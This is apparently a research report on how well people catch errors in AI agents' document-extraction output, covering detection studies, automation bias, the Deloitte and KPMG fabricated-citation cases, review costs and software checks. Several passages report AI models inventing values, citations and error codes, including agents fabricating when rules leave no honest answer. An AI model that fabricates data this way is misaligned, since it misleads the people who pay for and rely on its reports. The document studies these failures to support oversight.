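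| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% |
| Number stored as text | 15% |
| Date that fails after 1999 | 2% |

The typing error in the data is the closest of these to a wrong figure from an invoice, and two thirds of the participants missed it. About four in ten missed even the most noticeable errors.

In a 1993 study that Panko cites, experienced spreadsheet users finished their inspections sooner than beginners but found no more errors. Haste is a more consistent problem than inexperience. Software inspectors, who read program code for mistakes, detect fewer errors when they read faster, according to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a review of research on human error. Aurigemma and Panko report that inspectors also find a smaller share of the errors in longer sessions. Inspection teams therefore keep to about 100 statements and two hours per session.

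A second reviewer helps, though not as much as simple arithmetic suggests. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes a software experiment in which individuals found 23% of planted errors and teams of three found 44%. If three people missed errors independently, at least one of them would find

1 − 0.77³ ≈ 54%.

*Thinking is Bad* reports that individuals find 50% to 60% of the errors in spreadsheets and teams find up to 80%. Three people would find 88% to 94% between them if their misses were independent. The comparison is rough because a team discusses its findings and may drop some of them, but it fits the pattern in Anderson's results. Some errors are hard for nearly everyone to find, so later reviewers tend to miss what the first one missed.

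Reviewers also overestimate how well they have done. Panko argues that people notice the errors they correct but not the ones they miss, so each correction makes them more confident in the result. Every study he reviewed that measured confidence found overconfidence. A reviewer who usually finds 60% of errors and has just corrected six should expect about four to remain.

### Why rarer errors are easier to miss

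A better agent makes fewer errors, which can make each remaining one harder to find. The evidence comes mainly from studies of visual search, in which people look through many images for a target. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, as a stand-in for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

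A reviewer who has checked 300 fields and found them all correct expects the next one to be correct too, and needs stronger evidence than before to call it wrong. The reviewer no longer takes a second look at a slightly odd date, as they would have in a bad batch. This may even be sensible, because most odd-looking values in a good batch turn out to be right.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such decisions, makes the argument exact. Let *x* be how wrong a value looks to the reviewer. Correct values have an average *x* of 0 and wrong ones an average of *d*, with the same normal spread of 1 around each. The reviewer flags a value if *x* is above a threshold *t*. If a share *p* of the values is wrong, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes in total, counting misses and false alarms equally, with

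*t* = *d*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d*.

As *p* falls, the second term grows and so does the threshold. If *d* is 3, for example, the miss rate is about 7% when half the values are wrong.

| Share of values that are wrong | Threshold | Detection rate | False alarms among correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 78% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 3.0 | 49% | 0.1% |

The detection rate in this calculation falls by almost half, even though the reviewer sees equally well in every row and is trying to be accurate. Real people seem to adjust their thresholds less, since the participants in 2005 still found 70% of the targets when 1% of pictures had one. A reviewer who considers a miss much worse than a false alarm should also keep the threshold lower. If a missed error did 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best threshold at 1% would be the same as in the top row.

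People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes this as a low quitting threshold, meaning that people inspect less of the image before deciding it contains no target. It cites eye-tracking studies of radiologists in which more than a third of missed cancers were in areas the radiologist had never looked at directly. Attention may also drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared how 60 people searched when targets appeared in 10% and 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

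A better agent can leave fewer errors behind even when people detect a smaller share of them. With the 2005 figures, 10,000 pictures would contain 5,000 targets at the higher target rate, and people would miss 350 of them. At the lower rate, there would be 100 targets and people would miss 30. Targets fall by a factor of 50, but misses fall only by a factor of about 12. A company that assumed a constant detection rate would expect only seven misses at the lower target rate, about a quarter of the true number.

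People seem more likely to miss a kind of target when that kind is rare, even if other targets are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who mostly sees misread digits might keep catching those but overlook the occasional invented transaction.

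### How far the findings apply to documents

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people raised their threshold for reporting one by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large shift. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The true average shift is probably smaller, because the smaller studies reported the largest shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

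The shift was considerably larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people mostly find out from this feedback that they were right to report nothing, so they learn how seldom there is anything to find. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory experiments may overstate the effect in workplaces where such feedback is rare. An accounts clerk rarely gets such feedback, because nobody confirms each field as the clerk approves it.

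In some experiments, the rarity of targets had no effect without feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and of cancerous blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they received feedback. In the blood cell study, this was true of both experts and novices. They also cite a study of face matching, where people decide whether two pictures show the same person. Face matching is closer to document checking than searching for a tool is, because the reviewer compares two things whose positions are known. In that study too, rare mismatches were harder to catch only when people received feedback.

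When one category becomes rare in certain sorting tasks, people who get no feedback can start to include borderline cases that they would previously have left out. Similarly, a reviewer of a very accurate agent might raise more false alarms by querying harmless differences, such as "Ltd" for "Limited". This seems less likely for amounts, since a difference such as $882 for $832 leaves little room for interpretation.

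Other features of document work could make the effect worse than in the laboratory. Participants in a search experiment see every image, but a reviewer can approve a field without opening the source at all. Suppose that opening it costs *c*, that a missed error does harm *h*, and that the reviewer expects a share *p* of fields to be wrong. If opening the source always reveals the error, it is worth doing only when

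*p* × *h* > *c*.

If an error does 50 times as much harm as a check costs, the reviewer should open every source when the error rate is 3% and none when it is 1%. Few people do this calculation, but a reviewer who has a deadline and has found no errors for a week may well stop opening sources anyway. That reviewer would then catch almost no fabricated values, because they can't be recognized from the output alone.

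Fabrications cluster, which helps reviewers, because a wholly invented invoice is hard to miss once the source is open. But in most search experiments, people can easily overlook a single small target even when they are looking at the right picture.

Some misses in the laboratory are also accidental key presses. People who have pressed the "nothing there" key many times press it again before they have thought about the image, and they often catch the mistake if they can correct their last answer. An approval button for each field would encourage the same mistake, and letting people undo an approval might help.

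Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals (radiologists and airport screeners) and novices in how far rarity shifted the threshold. Time limits also made no reliable difference, although tasks with short limits tended to be simpler, which could hide an effect of the limits.

The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes to the task that were meant to remove it, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only one raised detection of rare targets. The researchers inserted short runs in which targets were common and people received feedback. People stayed more alert when they returned to the normal work, but they also raised more false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards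 for different targets were unequal. Managers can similarly plant errors to help reviewers find rare ones.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output or advice instead of checking it oneself. A reviewer may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or may follow wrong advice even though contrary evidence is available. A separate effect is that people miss more errors when errors are rare, even if no machine has suggested an answer. The two effects can reinforce each other, since people who work with a machine that is usually right have reason to trust it and see few errors that would keep them alert.

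Aurigemma and Panko cite a 2005 study in which students who used a grammar checker wrote papers with worse grammar than students who had none, because they often accepted the program's poor suggestions. A person reviewing an agent's spreadsheet is in a similar position, because it is easier to accept a complete answer than to replace it.

But people don't always defer to machines. The office worker with the image-only bills gave up on a program that read them badly, and the professional who checked some of the investment memos found errors in them. Both had a reason to look at the source, because the worker had seen the program fail and the professional's task was to compare the memos with their sources. These individual cases show that reviewers can resist automation bias, but not how often they do.

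The information shown next to a value could change how readily a reviewer accepts it. Confidence scores would help if errors got low scores, but GPT-4.1's scores were higher than usual when it wrongly gave the same amount twice on a cheque. A reviewer who started with the lowest scores would have left these errors until last. A fluent explanation can also reassure a reader without revealing what is missing, as in the law firm task.

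A link to the source is more promising because it makes the value easier to check, but it helps only if the reviewer opens it. The link alone may also make a value look verified. When it leads to the wrong document, as the citations often did in the balance sheet test, the reviewer has to find the right one before checking the value. These points are inferences from the models' errors. An experiment would need to vary the scores, explanations and links to measure how each affects detection.

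### Errors that outsiders found after publication

Errors can get past the people who are supposed to check for them and into published reports. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to conduct an independent assurance review of the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The review was meant to give the government something it could rely on. According to *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a story from the *Australian Financial Review*, the final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited three academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

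Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, reported the problem; neither Deloitte nor the department had done so. Cyber Daily explains that he recognised it because the report attributed invented material to his colleagues. He contacted a journalist, and emails released by DEWR show a senior official asking Deloitte for an explanation by the end of the day after the journalist's enquiry. DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* include a second enquiry, on 27 August, about the report's citations of court cases.

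The report is dated 4 July, and the newspaper's first story appeared seven weeks later, on 22 August. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* also gives 4 July as the publication date, but the *Australian Financial Review* puts the gap at less than a month, which would mean the report came out in late July. Either way, the errors were public for weeks before anyone reported them.

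Deloitte's corrected version of 3 October removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, but it also needed correcting. A further update replaced it on 3 February 2026, according to DEWR's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), which doesn't list the changes. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000. In a letter of apology dated 14 October 2025, Deloitte accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". The firm had a review process that might have found the errors, but the case provides little evidence of how well that process works when people follow it.

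People took longer to find the errors in a report by KPMG, another of the four largest accounting firms. KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025, presenting it as a summary of an annual worldwide study of customer experience, and withdrew it about eight months later, in June 2026. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined the report's 45 citations. Going Concern quotes the results: five pointed accurately to real sources, 28 had altered titles or invented details attached to a real source, and 12 were too vague or flawed to judge. A patient reader could therefore trace many of the 40 faulty citations to something real.

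GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but the *Financial Times* also verified inaccuracies in KPMG's report, as Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI* notes. UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the newspaper that the report's claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading, according to *KPMG pulls report on AI usage due to apparent hallucinations* (2026). They knew at once whether the claims were true, and a reviewer at KPMG could have asked them before publication. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* suggests that careless use of AI search was the likely cause.

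Expert review does not reliably prevent such errors either. In *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, Goldman (2026) reports GPTZero's claim that papers accepted by NeurIPS contained more than 100 invented citations. If the claim is right, those citations got past expert reviewers. Reviewers mostly judge a paper's argument and results, though, and few look up every reference.

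These cases cannot provide a detection rate, because they include only errors that somebody caught, and nobody knows how many similar reports remain uncorrected. The errors in these cases were also easier to catch than most errors in private documents. Anyone with an internet connection can look up a citation, and Rudge and the organisations KPMG named could recognise false claims about people or projects they knew. Far fewer people read a company's ledger, and perhaps only the person who holds the bank statement can tell that a payment in it is fabricated.

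## What does manual review cost?

Checking an agent's output against the source takes paid staff time. If checking takes nearly as long as typing the data in by hand, the agent saves little, however fast it works.

### Where the time goes

Someone who types in an invoice has to open it, find each value and type it. A reviewer also opens the invoice and finds each value, but compares it with the agent's version instead of typing it. The reviewer then corrects any errors and records the check, so that an auditor or colleague can rely on it later. Missed errors also have a cost, which appears only when somebody pays the wrong amount or acts on a wrong record.

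The table splits up the work for an invoice with 40 fields. The times are illustrative, not measured.

| Step | Typing by hand | Reviewing the agent's output |
|---|---|---|
| Open the invoice | 20 s | 20 s |
| Find 40 values, 3 seconds each | 120 s | 120 s |
| Type 40 values, 5.5 seconds each | 220 s | |
| Compare 40 values, 2 seconds each | | 80 s |
| Record the check | | 20 s |
| Total | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |

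The agent saves only the difference in time between typing the values and comparing them, minus the time spent on the record. More than half of the review time goes to opening the invoice and finding the values. The agent shortens this part only if it shows where on the page each value came from.

Checking an invented value can take as long as filling in the field by hand. A reviewer can stop reading once they find a real value, but they have to read the whole document to establish that a value is missing. Suppose a contract has 12 pages, each takes 20 seconds to read, and a renewal date is equally likely to be on any of them. The reviewer will find a real date after 6.5 pages on average, or 130 seconds. If the contract has no renewal date, the reviewer must read all 12 pages, which takes 240 seconds. A person filling in the form by hand would also have read all 12 before leaving the field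 blank, so the agent has saved no time on that field. The reviewer may even take longer, because seeing a precise date on the screen can make them think they missed it and look again.

### The saving per document

Let *M* be the cost of entering one document by hand and *R* the cost of reviewing the agent's version in full. A share *q* of the documents contain an error. The reviewer catches a share *d* of these faulty documents and corrects each at a cost of *F*. Each faulty document that the reviewer misses causes a loss of *L*. With every cost in money, the average saving per document is

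*S* = *M* − *R* − *qdF* − *q*(1 − *d*)*L*.

In the hypothetical batch of 1,000 invoices, about a third contained an error if errors were independent, so *q* is 0.33. Suppose that staff cost $40 an hour, manual entry takes 6 minutes, review takes 4, a correction takes 2, and the reviewer catches 80% of the faulty invoices. The time saved per invoice is

6 − 4 − 0.33 × 0.8 × 2 ≈ 1.5 minutes,

which is worth $0.98. For the whole batch, that comes to about 25 hours or $980.

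The reviewer also misses 66 faulty invoices, or 6.6% of the batch. The saving disappears if each of them costs the firm more than

0.98 / 0.066 ≈ $15.

At $40 an hour, $15 pays for about 22 minutes of work. Fixing a wrong total could easily take longer if it leads to a phone call, a corrected payment and a new ledger entry.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as the next table shows by changing them one at a time.

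| Change to the example | Time saved per invoice | Value of that time | Loss per missed faulty invoice that removes the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 min | $0.98 | $15 |
| Reviewer catches 60% of faulty invoices | 1.6 min | $1.07 | $8 |
| Review takes 5 minutes | 0.5 min | $0.31 | $5 |
| Review takes 6 minutes | −0.5 min | −$0.35 | No saving to remove |
| Only 4% of invoices are faulty | 1.9 min | $1.29 | $161 |

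When a firm measures only how long the work takes, a reviewer who misses more errors appears to save more time, because nobody spends time correcting the missed errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, reports an experiment with this result, though its reviewer was an AI model, not a person. When the instructions overstated the reliability of the model that had drafted the work, the reviewer finished sooner but missed incorrect figures.

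The bottom row is for a batch in which the 400 wrong fields fall ten to an invoice. An invoice with ten wrong fields probably does more harm and takes longer to correct than an invoice with one, so the limit of $161 is less comfortable than it looks.

The formula leaves out the price of the agent itself. Processing charges are often tiny. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026), which used machines to transcribe old directories of doctors, reports charges of about €0.03 a page, against €14.70 for manual transcription with double entry. But the €0.03 excludes engineering, hardware and review, which can cost far more than the processing. If a firm spent $10,000 setting up its invoice agent, it would have to process about 10,200 invoices, saving $0.98 on each, to recover the money, even if no missed error did any harm.

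### When the typist makes mistakes too

So far, the example has assumed that people never make a mistake when they enter data by hand. If a share *m* of manually entered documents are faulty and each causes the same loss *L*, the saving becomes

*S* = *M* − *R* − *qdF* − [*q*(1 − *d*) − *m*]*L*.

The agent and its reviewer leave 6.6% of the invoices faulty. To match that, a typist could get no more than 0.17% of fields wrong, and many people do worse. Even with 99% of fields correct, the top of Panko's range for spreadsheet entry, the typist would leave about a third of the invoices faulty. The agent with a reviewer would then be both faster and more accurate, and a higher loss per error would strengthen the case for using it.

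Some firms already have a second person check the typist's work. *JobBench* (2026) quotes an official American description of data-entry work that includes comparing data with source documents, or entering them again, to detect errors. If the typist and the agent make equally many errors and the reviewer catches the same share, these firms' costs of review, correction and missed errors stay the same, and the agent saves the whole of *M*, or $4 per invoice. The same agent could therefore save one firm $4 per invoice and another less than $1, depending on how carefully each firm checked its data before.

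Studies of medical data suggest that error-free manual entry is unrealistic. *Real-World Application of an AI-Assisted Digital Workflow for Clinical Observational Data Collection* describes a pilot in Indian dermatology departments. When staff filled in paper forms and later typed them up, 8.5% of fields were wrong, compared with 2.4% in a workflow with AI. In *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*, people reviewing eye patients' records were right 82% of the time by hand and 97% of the time with AI assistance. Invoices are usually easier to read than patient records, so error rates in ordinary bookkeeping may be lower.

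### How long checking takes in practice

Most published timings come from health research, where staff often copy values from records into databases. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) asked three doctors and a medical student to extract data on 20 patients each. They searched the records themselves for ten patients, and for the other ten they reviewed and corrected a language model's output, which quoted the records for each value. One click opened the full note at the relevant passage.

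The median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes with manual search to 3.6 minutes, including corrections, and accuracy rose from 68% to 89%. Neuse and colleagues suggest that people searching by hand may stop once they find a plausible value or may overlook a mention, which is easy to do when a typical patient has about 280 notes. Some answers counted as manual errors may reflect differences of judgement, because a single clinician decided the correct answers and independent reviewers agreed with each other only 70% of the time.

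Reviewers saved the most time on values that were hard to find. The median time for the date of diagnosis fell from 65 to 13 seconds, while the time for smoking history did not change significantly. This fits the breakdown above, in which reviewers spend more time finding values than comparing them. But the software displayed only values that the model had extracted, so part of the time saved may have come from reviewers not looking for values the model had missed.

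AI output also saved time in other studies. Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, timed 13 clinical trial coordinators extracting information from trial plans, and report that the coordinators finished at least 40% faster with AI assistance. All three researchers work for the company that developed the software. The saving was smaller in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, where two researchers extracted data from published trials and said that the AI output needed checking but helped them find the right place in the paper.

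*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which five reviewers completed 20 tasks on articles about mpox. After adjustment for differences between reviewers and articles, AI assistance saved 7.9 minutes per article, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes lost to 17.3 minutes saved. The reviewers also had to assess each article and propose a clinical action without AI, which limited the possible saving.

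| Material | Who did the work | By hand | With AI output to check | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel patients' records | 4 clinicians | 9.4 min | 3.6 min | 62% |
| Published clinical trials, per task | 2 researchers | 114 s | 83 s | 27% |
| Articles on mpox | 5 reviewers | 34.5 min | 27.5 min | 20%, not statistically significant |

The dermatology pilot reported a larger reduction, from 24.4 to 7.5 minutes per record. Its manual method required staff to write everything on paper before typing it, so some of the time saved came from skipping the handwritten step.

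Claims of savings above 90% often leave out checking or allow little time for it. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) compares 450 minutes of human work on 150 interview transcripts with 25 minutes of clicking in a program, a reduction of 94%. It leaves out verification on the grounds that human work needs it too. This is reasonable if an organisation checks both, but including verification still lowers the percentage. If each transcript took one minute to verify either way, the totals would be 600 and 175 minutes, a reduction of 71%.

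*Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* reports that physicians spent about 1,025 hours on 1,336 breast cancer cases by hand and about 96 hours on 1,734 other cases with a model. The work with the model took 12 days, two of them for validation. If the physicians worked the same number of hours each day, they spent about half a minute validating each case, which leaves little time to compare every value with the patient's record.

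**Invoices and audits.** Gosmar and Zenezini (2026) report in *MADP* that reviewers spent an average of 45 seconds on each document flagged by an invoice-processing system, compared with about 120 seconds for manual processing. One of the two researchers works for the company behind the system. The review times cover only flagged documents, and the software highlighted the least certain fields, so the times do not show how long a full review would take.

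Gosmar and Zenezini also project that a company with 100,000 invoices a year could reduce its staff from 23 to 7. Their timings do not support this. At 120 seconds each, 100,000 invoices take about 3,300 hours, the work of roughly two full-time employees, but the projection includes 20 people for data entry and validation. It also includes five people to review 15% of the invoices, which would take under 190 hours a year at 45 seconds each. Gosmar and Zenezini say the staffing includes overheads, but overheads would have to take up most of everyone's time to explain the difference.

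*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports median running times of 7 to 12 minutes for AI agents on audit tasks that would take auditors an estimated 2 to 12 hours. The estimates leave out senior review and the correction of mistakes, so the paper does not treat the difference as time saved.

Good data on how long people take to review insurance claims and legal files seems scarce, perhaps because review time is difficult to measure outside a controlled experiment. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) tested AI extraction with human verification during real reviews of medical evidence and found it hard to track time consistently (*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model*).

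### When AI makes people slower

In an October 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, workers could use any tools they liked. Those who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used no AI. Those who handed whole tasks to AI were 17.7% slower, partly because they spent extra time verifying, debugging and correcting its output. In the formula's terms, their review and corrections cost more than doing the work by hand.

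About a quarter of the 48 recorded workflows involved AI, and three quarters of those used it for single steps, so the 17.7% figure comes from only about three workflows. The workers also chose how to use AI, and Wang and colleagues suspect that less skilled workers were more likely to hand over a whole task. These workers might have been slower without AI too.

The human workers in the study charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the OpenHands agents cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. At $40 an hour, the difference would pay for 34 to 36 minutes of checking. That might be plenty for a short spreadsheet, but it would cover little of the work if the agent failed and someone had to redo the task. The human workers' average success rate was 84.6%, compared with 34.5% and 50.3% for the two agents. Newer agents would probably do better.

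### The $186 estimate for "workslop"

A widely repeated estimate puts the cost of poor AI output at $186 per employee per month. It comes from a survey by BetterUp, a company that sells coaching and workplace software, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. BetterUp surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online in August and September 2025. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in the *Harvard Business Review*, using "workslop" to mean AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to advance a task.

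About 41% of respondents had received workslop in the previous month, and they reported spending an average of one hour and 56 minutes on each instance. The researchers combined these times with respondents' reported salaries to get $186 a month. They then estimated the cost for an organisation with 10,000 workers at more than $9 million a year:

10,000 × 0.41 × $186 × 12 ≈ $9.2 million.

This calculation applies the $186 only to the 41% of employees who received workslop, which averages about $76 a month across all employees. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* gives $186 as the monthly cost per employee, and The Next Web (2026) repeats this. If that were right, the total would be about $22 million.

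The $76 also doesn't measure the extra cost of AI. Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, objects that people also send each other bad work without AI, and that the survey asked about bad AI work but not about good AI work that saved time. Respondents also had to guess whether the work they received was made with AI.

In AB magazine's *stop the workslop*, BetterUp researcher Alex Liebscher says that each instance takes about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had not used AI. This gives a rough idea of how much the first objection matters. If people would have sent the same number of poor documents without AI, only 20 of the 116 minutes are due to AI, and the extra cost is about $32 a month for each recipient, or $13 for each employee.

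The survey is reasonable evidence that many office workers believe they spend time dealing with poor AI output. It is weak evidence of the cost of checking extracted data, because workslop includes vague slides and long emails. The $186 figure also covers only the bad work that respondents noticed, so it leaves out errors such as invented totals that nobody caught.

### What sensitive documents add

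Privacy rules restrict who may check a document and add work for those who do. In the United States, the Privacy and Security Rules under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, cover health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and their contractors. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule covers customer information at many financial firms other than banks, including mortgage brokers and tax preparers. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in general.

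| | HIPAA rules | Safeguards Rule | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may view a record | Staff whose duties require it, and normally only the parts they need | Users who need the information for their duties | People whose access serves a stated purpose, with no more data than the purpose requires |
| Outside reviewers | Need a written contract, which must also bind their subcontractors | The firm must choose capable providers, bind them by contract and reassess them periodically | Need a contract and documented instructions, and may not add subcontractors without permission; transfers outside the European Economic Area have further conditions |
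| Records of access | Systems must record activity, and the organisation must review the records regularly | The firm must monitor and log what authorised users do | No specific rule on logs, but the organisation must keep data secure and be able to demonstrate compliance |

None of these rules forbids checking. A reviewer who compares dates of birth needs to see them, and the GDPR requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data, such as an invented date of birth. But a clinic may have to use its own trained staff, who may cost more than outside reviewers. An ordinary invoice between two companies contains less information that these rules protect, although a confidentiality agreement may restrict who can see the prices.

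Higher wages for reviewers with access to sensitive documents do not necessarily make the agent a worse choice, because a person typing the data would need access too. At $80 an hour, the 1.5 minutes saved in the invoice example would be worth $1.96. Extra steps that apply only to review reduce the saving more. If a secure login and a formal record of the check added one minute to each review, the time saved would fall by two thirds, and a loss of about $5 per missed faulty invoice would cancel the rest of the saving. However, access logs may show whether a reviewer opened the source before approving the values.

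The rules can also limit the choice of model. Neuse and colleagues ran their models on the hospital system's own computers and excluded DeepSeek R1 and Qwen for regulatory reasons, despite favourable reports about both. The two remaining models were 69% and 59% accurate before human correction. *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* likewise describes a model run in an environment set up to comply with HIPAA. If the permitted model makes more errors than the best one available, *q* rises, and so does the cost of corrections and missed errors.

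Redacting documents can let more people review them, but it can also hide the values that need checking. One HIPAA standard for removing patients' identities lists 18 kinds of information to take out, including names, account numbers and every part of a date about the patient except the year. A reviewer using a redacted copy could check a blood test result but not a full date of birth or the day of an operation. If a quarter of the errors in the invoice example were in hidden fields, the detection rate would fall from 80% to 60%, and a loss of $8 per missed faulty invoice would be enough to cancel the saving.

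The agent may also do worse with a redacted copy, since redacted values led to the highest rate of dishonest answers in the experiment by Sethi and colleagues. If the agent invented a date of birth because the real one was redacted, a reviewer with the same copy could see that the date had no visible source but could not correct it.

Showing the reviewer only a small crop of the page around each value would expose less of the document and make the value quicker to find. This could work well for a total that is on the page, but the reviewer still has to see the whole document to confirm that a value is missing.

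## Which errors can ordinary software catch?

A program without a language model can check an agent's output almost instantly and at very little cost. But it finds only errors that break a rule, and an invented value may not break any.

The hypothetical invoice used earlier has line items of $400, $350 and $90, tax of 5% and a total of $882. Its number is 10457, its date is 3 March and payment is due within 30 days. It also lists a delivery note number, 20418. The table shows three records that an agent might produce from this invoice, each with one error.

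| Field | Invoice | Transposed digits | Invented item | Wrong field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | 10457 | 10457 | 10457 | **20418** |
| Line items | $400, $350, $90 | $400, $350, $90 | $400, $350, $90, **$30** | $400, $350, $90 |
| Tax | $42 | $42 | **$43.50** | $42 |
| Total | $882 | **$828** | **$913.50** | $882 |

The first fault makes the firm underpay the supplier, and the second makes it overpay. With the third, the firm may pay twice, because it will not recognise the invoice number if the supplier sends the invoice again.

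### Formats, check digits and dates

A format check confirms that a date is a real date or that an invoice number has five digits. A range check confirms that an amount lies within set limits. These checks catch blanks, stray text and errors such as a lost decimal point that turns $882.00 into $88,200. They catch few fabricated values, because models nearly always write well-formed ones. They also flag unusual but genuine values, such as the negative total on a credit note.

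A format check that rejects blanks can encourage fabrication because, like a template with no place to report a failure, it gives the agent no way to report that a value is missing. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), from JPMorgan's AI research group, reports that agents fabricated when no honest answer satisfied all their rules, for example by inventing error codes. Those rules covered matters such as staying in character and restricting access to data, but a required field can create the same conflict. The template should therefore accept "not found" as an answer.

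Many bank account and tax numbers contain check digits, which the issuer calculates from the rest of the number. To test an IBAN, a program moves the first four characters to the end, turns each letter into a two-digit number and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. The test catches every error that changes one digit or swaps two neighbouring digits, because these always change the remainder. A number invented at random has about a 1 in 97 chance of passing. The test is useful because models were least accurate on IBANs in Berghaus and colleagues' tests on clean invoices.

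Check digits cannot show that an account belongs to the supplier, so another company's real account number passes the test. An agent that can run code could also calculate valid check digits for an invented number. False alarms are rare and come mostly from applying the wrong country's rule. Ordinary invoice numbers usually have no check digits, so the test cannot catch the error in the record with the delivery-note number.

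Software can also compare dates, for example to check that an invoice's due date does not come before its issue date. *LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking mortgage documents at the Canadian bank BMO, includes an error that such a comparison can miss. A payslip shows that the pay period ended on 15 October 2011 but gives no start date. The model enters the payment date, 14 October, as the start date, and the record passes because the two dates are in the right order. A rule about the length of pay periods would flag the error, but it would also flag a new employee's genuinely short first period.

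### Sums and accounting identities

The line items and tax on the example invoice add up to $882, so a sum check flags the total of $828 but doesn't show which figure is wrong. The check misses the invented $30 item, because the agent adjusted the tax and total to fit, and the wrong invoice number, which isn't part of any sum.

Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, measured what such checks catch on receipts from two public collections. They trained a small language model to extract the data, then rejected any record that had a broken format, contained a value missing from the receipt's recognised text, or had amounts that did not add up to within 0.5%. Their published percentages work out as follows for every 100 receipts.

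| | Simpler receipts | More complex receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Records with at least one error | 26 | 83 |
| Faulty records that the checks rejected | 12 | 48 |
| Fully correct records | 74 | 17 |
| Correct records that the checks rejected | 3 | 5 |

On the simpler receipts, only the sum checks rejected any records, and they caught slightly under half of the faulty ones. The rest may contain errors that no sum covers, such as a wrong item name. A record is also more likely to pass if the model leaves values out. If the model extracts only the line items, the program calculates the total from them, so the two always match.

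Hemmer and colleagues also ran the sum checks on their own corrected labels, and 3.5% of the simpler receipts and 4.5% of the others failed. The most common cause was confusion between commas and full stops in amounts. Other receipts had illegible figures or discounts that the rules did not allow for, and some shops had added up wrongly. When the shop's total is wrong, the check flags an agent that copies it faithfully but not one that quietly corrects it.

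A firm without an answer key can still measure how often its extracted figures are consistent with each other. In *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract tables from seven volumes (1,054 pages) of budget documents from the Indian state of Karnataka. Entries added up to their stated total in about 80% of 1,634 checks, and totals from two different tables matched in 96% of 677 checks. The program traced each failure to a page and row, so a person could start with the 359 failures instead of reading every page.

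The share of consistency checks a tool passes can differ from the share of fields it gets right. One wrong entry can make a whole group fail, and two errors that cancel each other can pass. *Invoice Information Extraction* reports that one tool got 94% of fields right and passed 93% of consistency checks, but an invoice that passed could still contain errors.

The same method works outside accounting. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes a system that recalculates each percentage in a clinical trial report from the number of patients. If a table gives 18 of 120 patients as 12.0%, the program reports the row and column of the error and the recalculated value, 15.0%. An invented count with a matching percentage would pass, and a difference in rounding rules could cause a false alarm.

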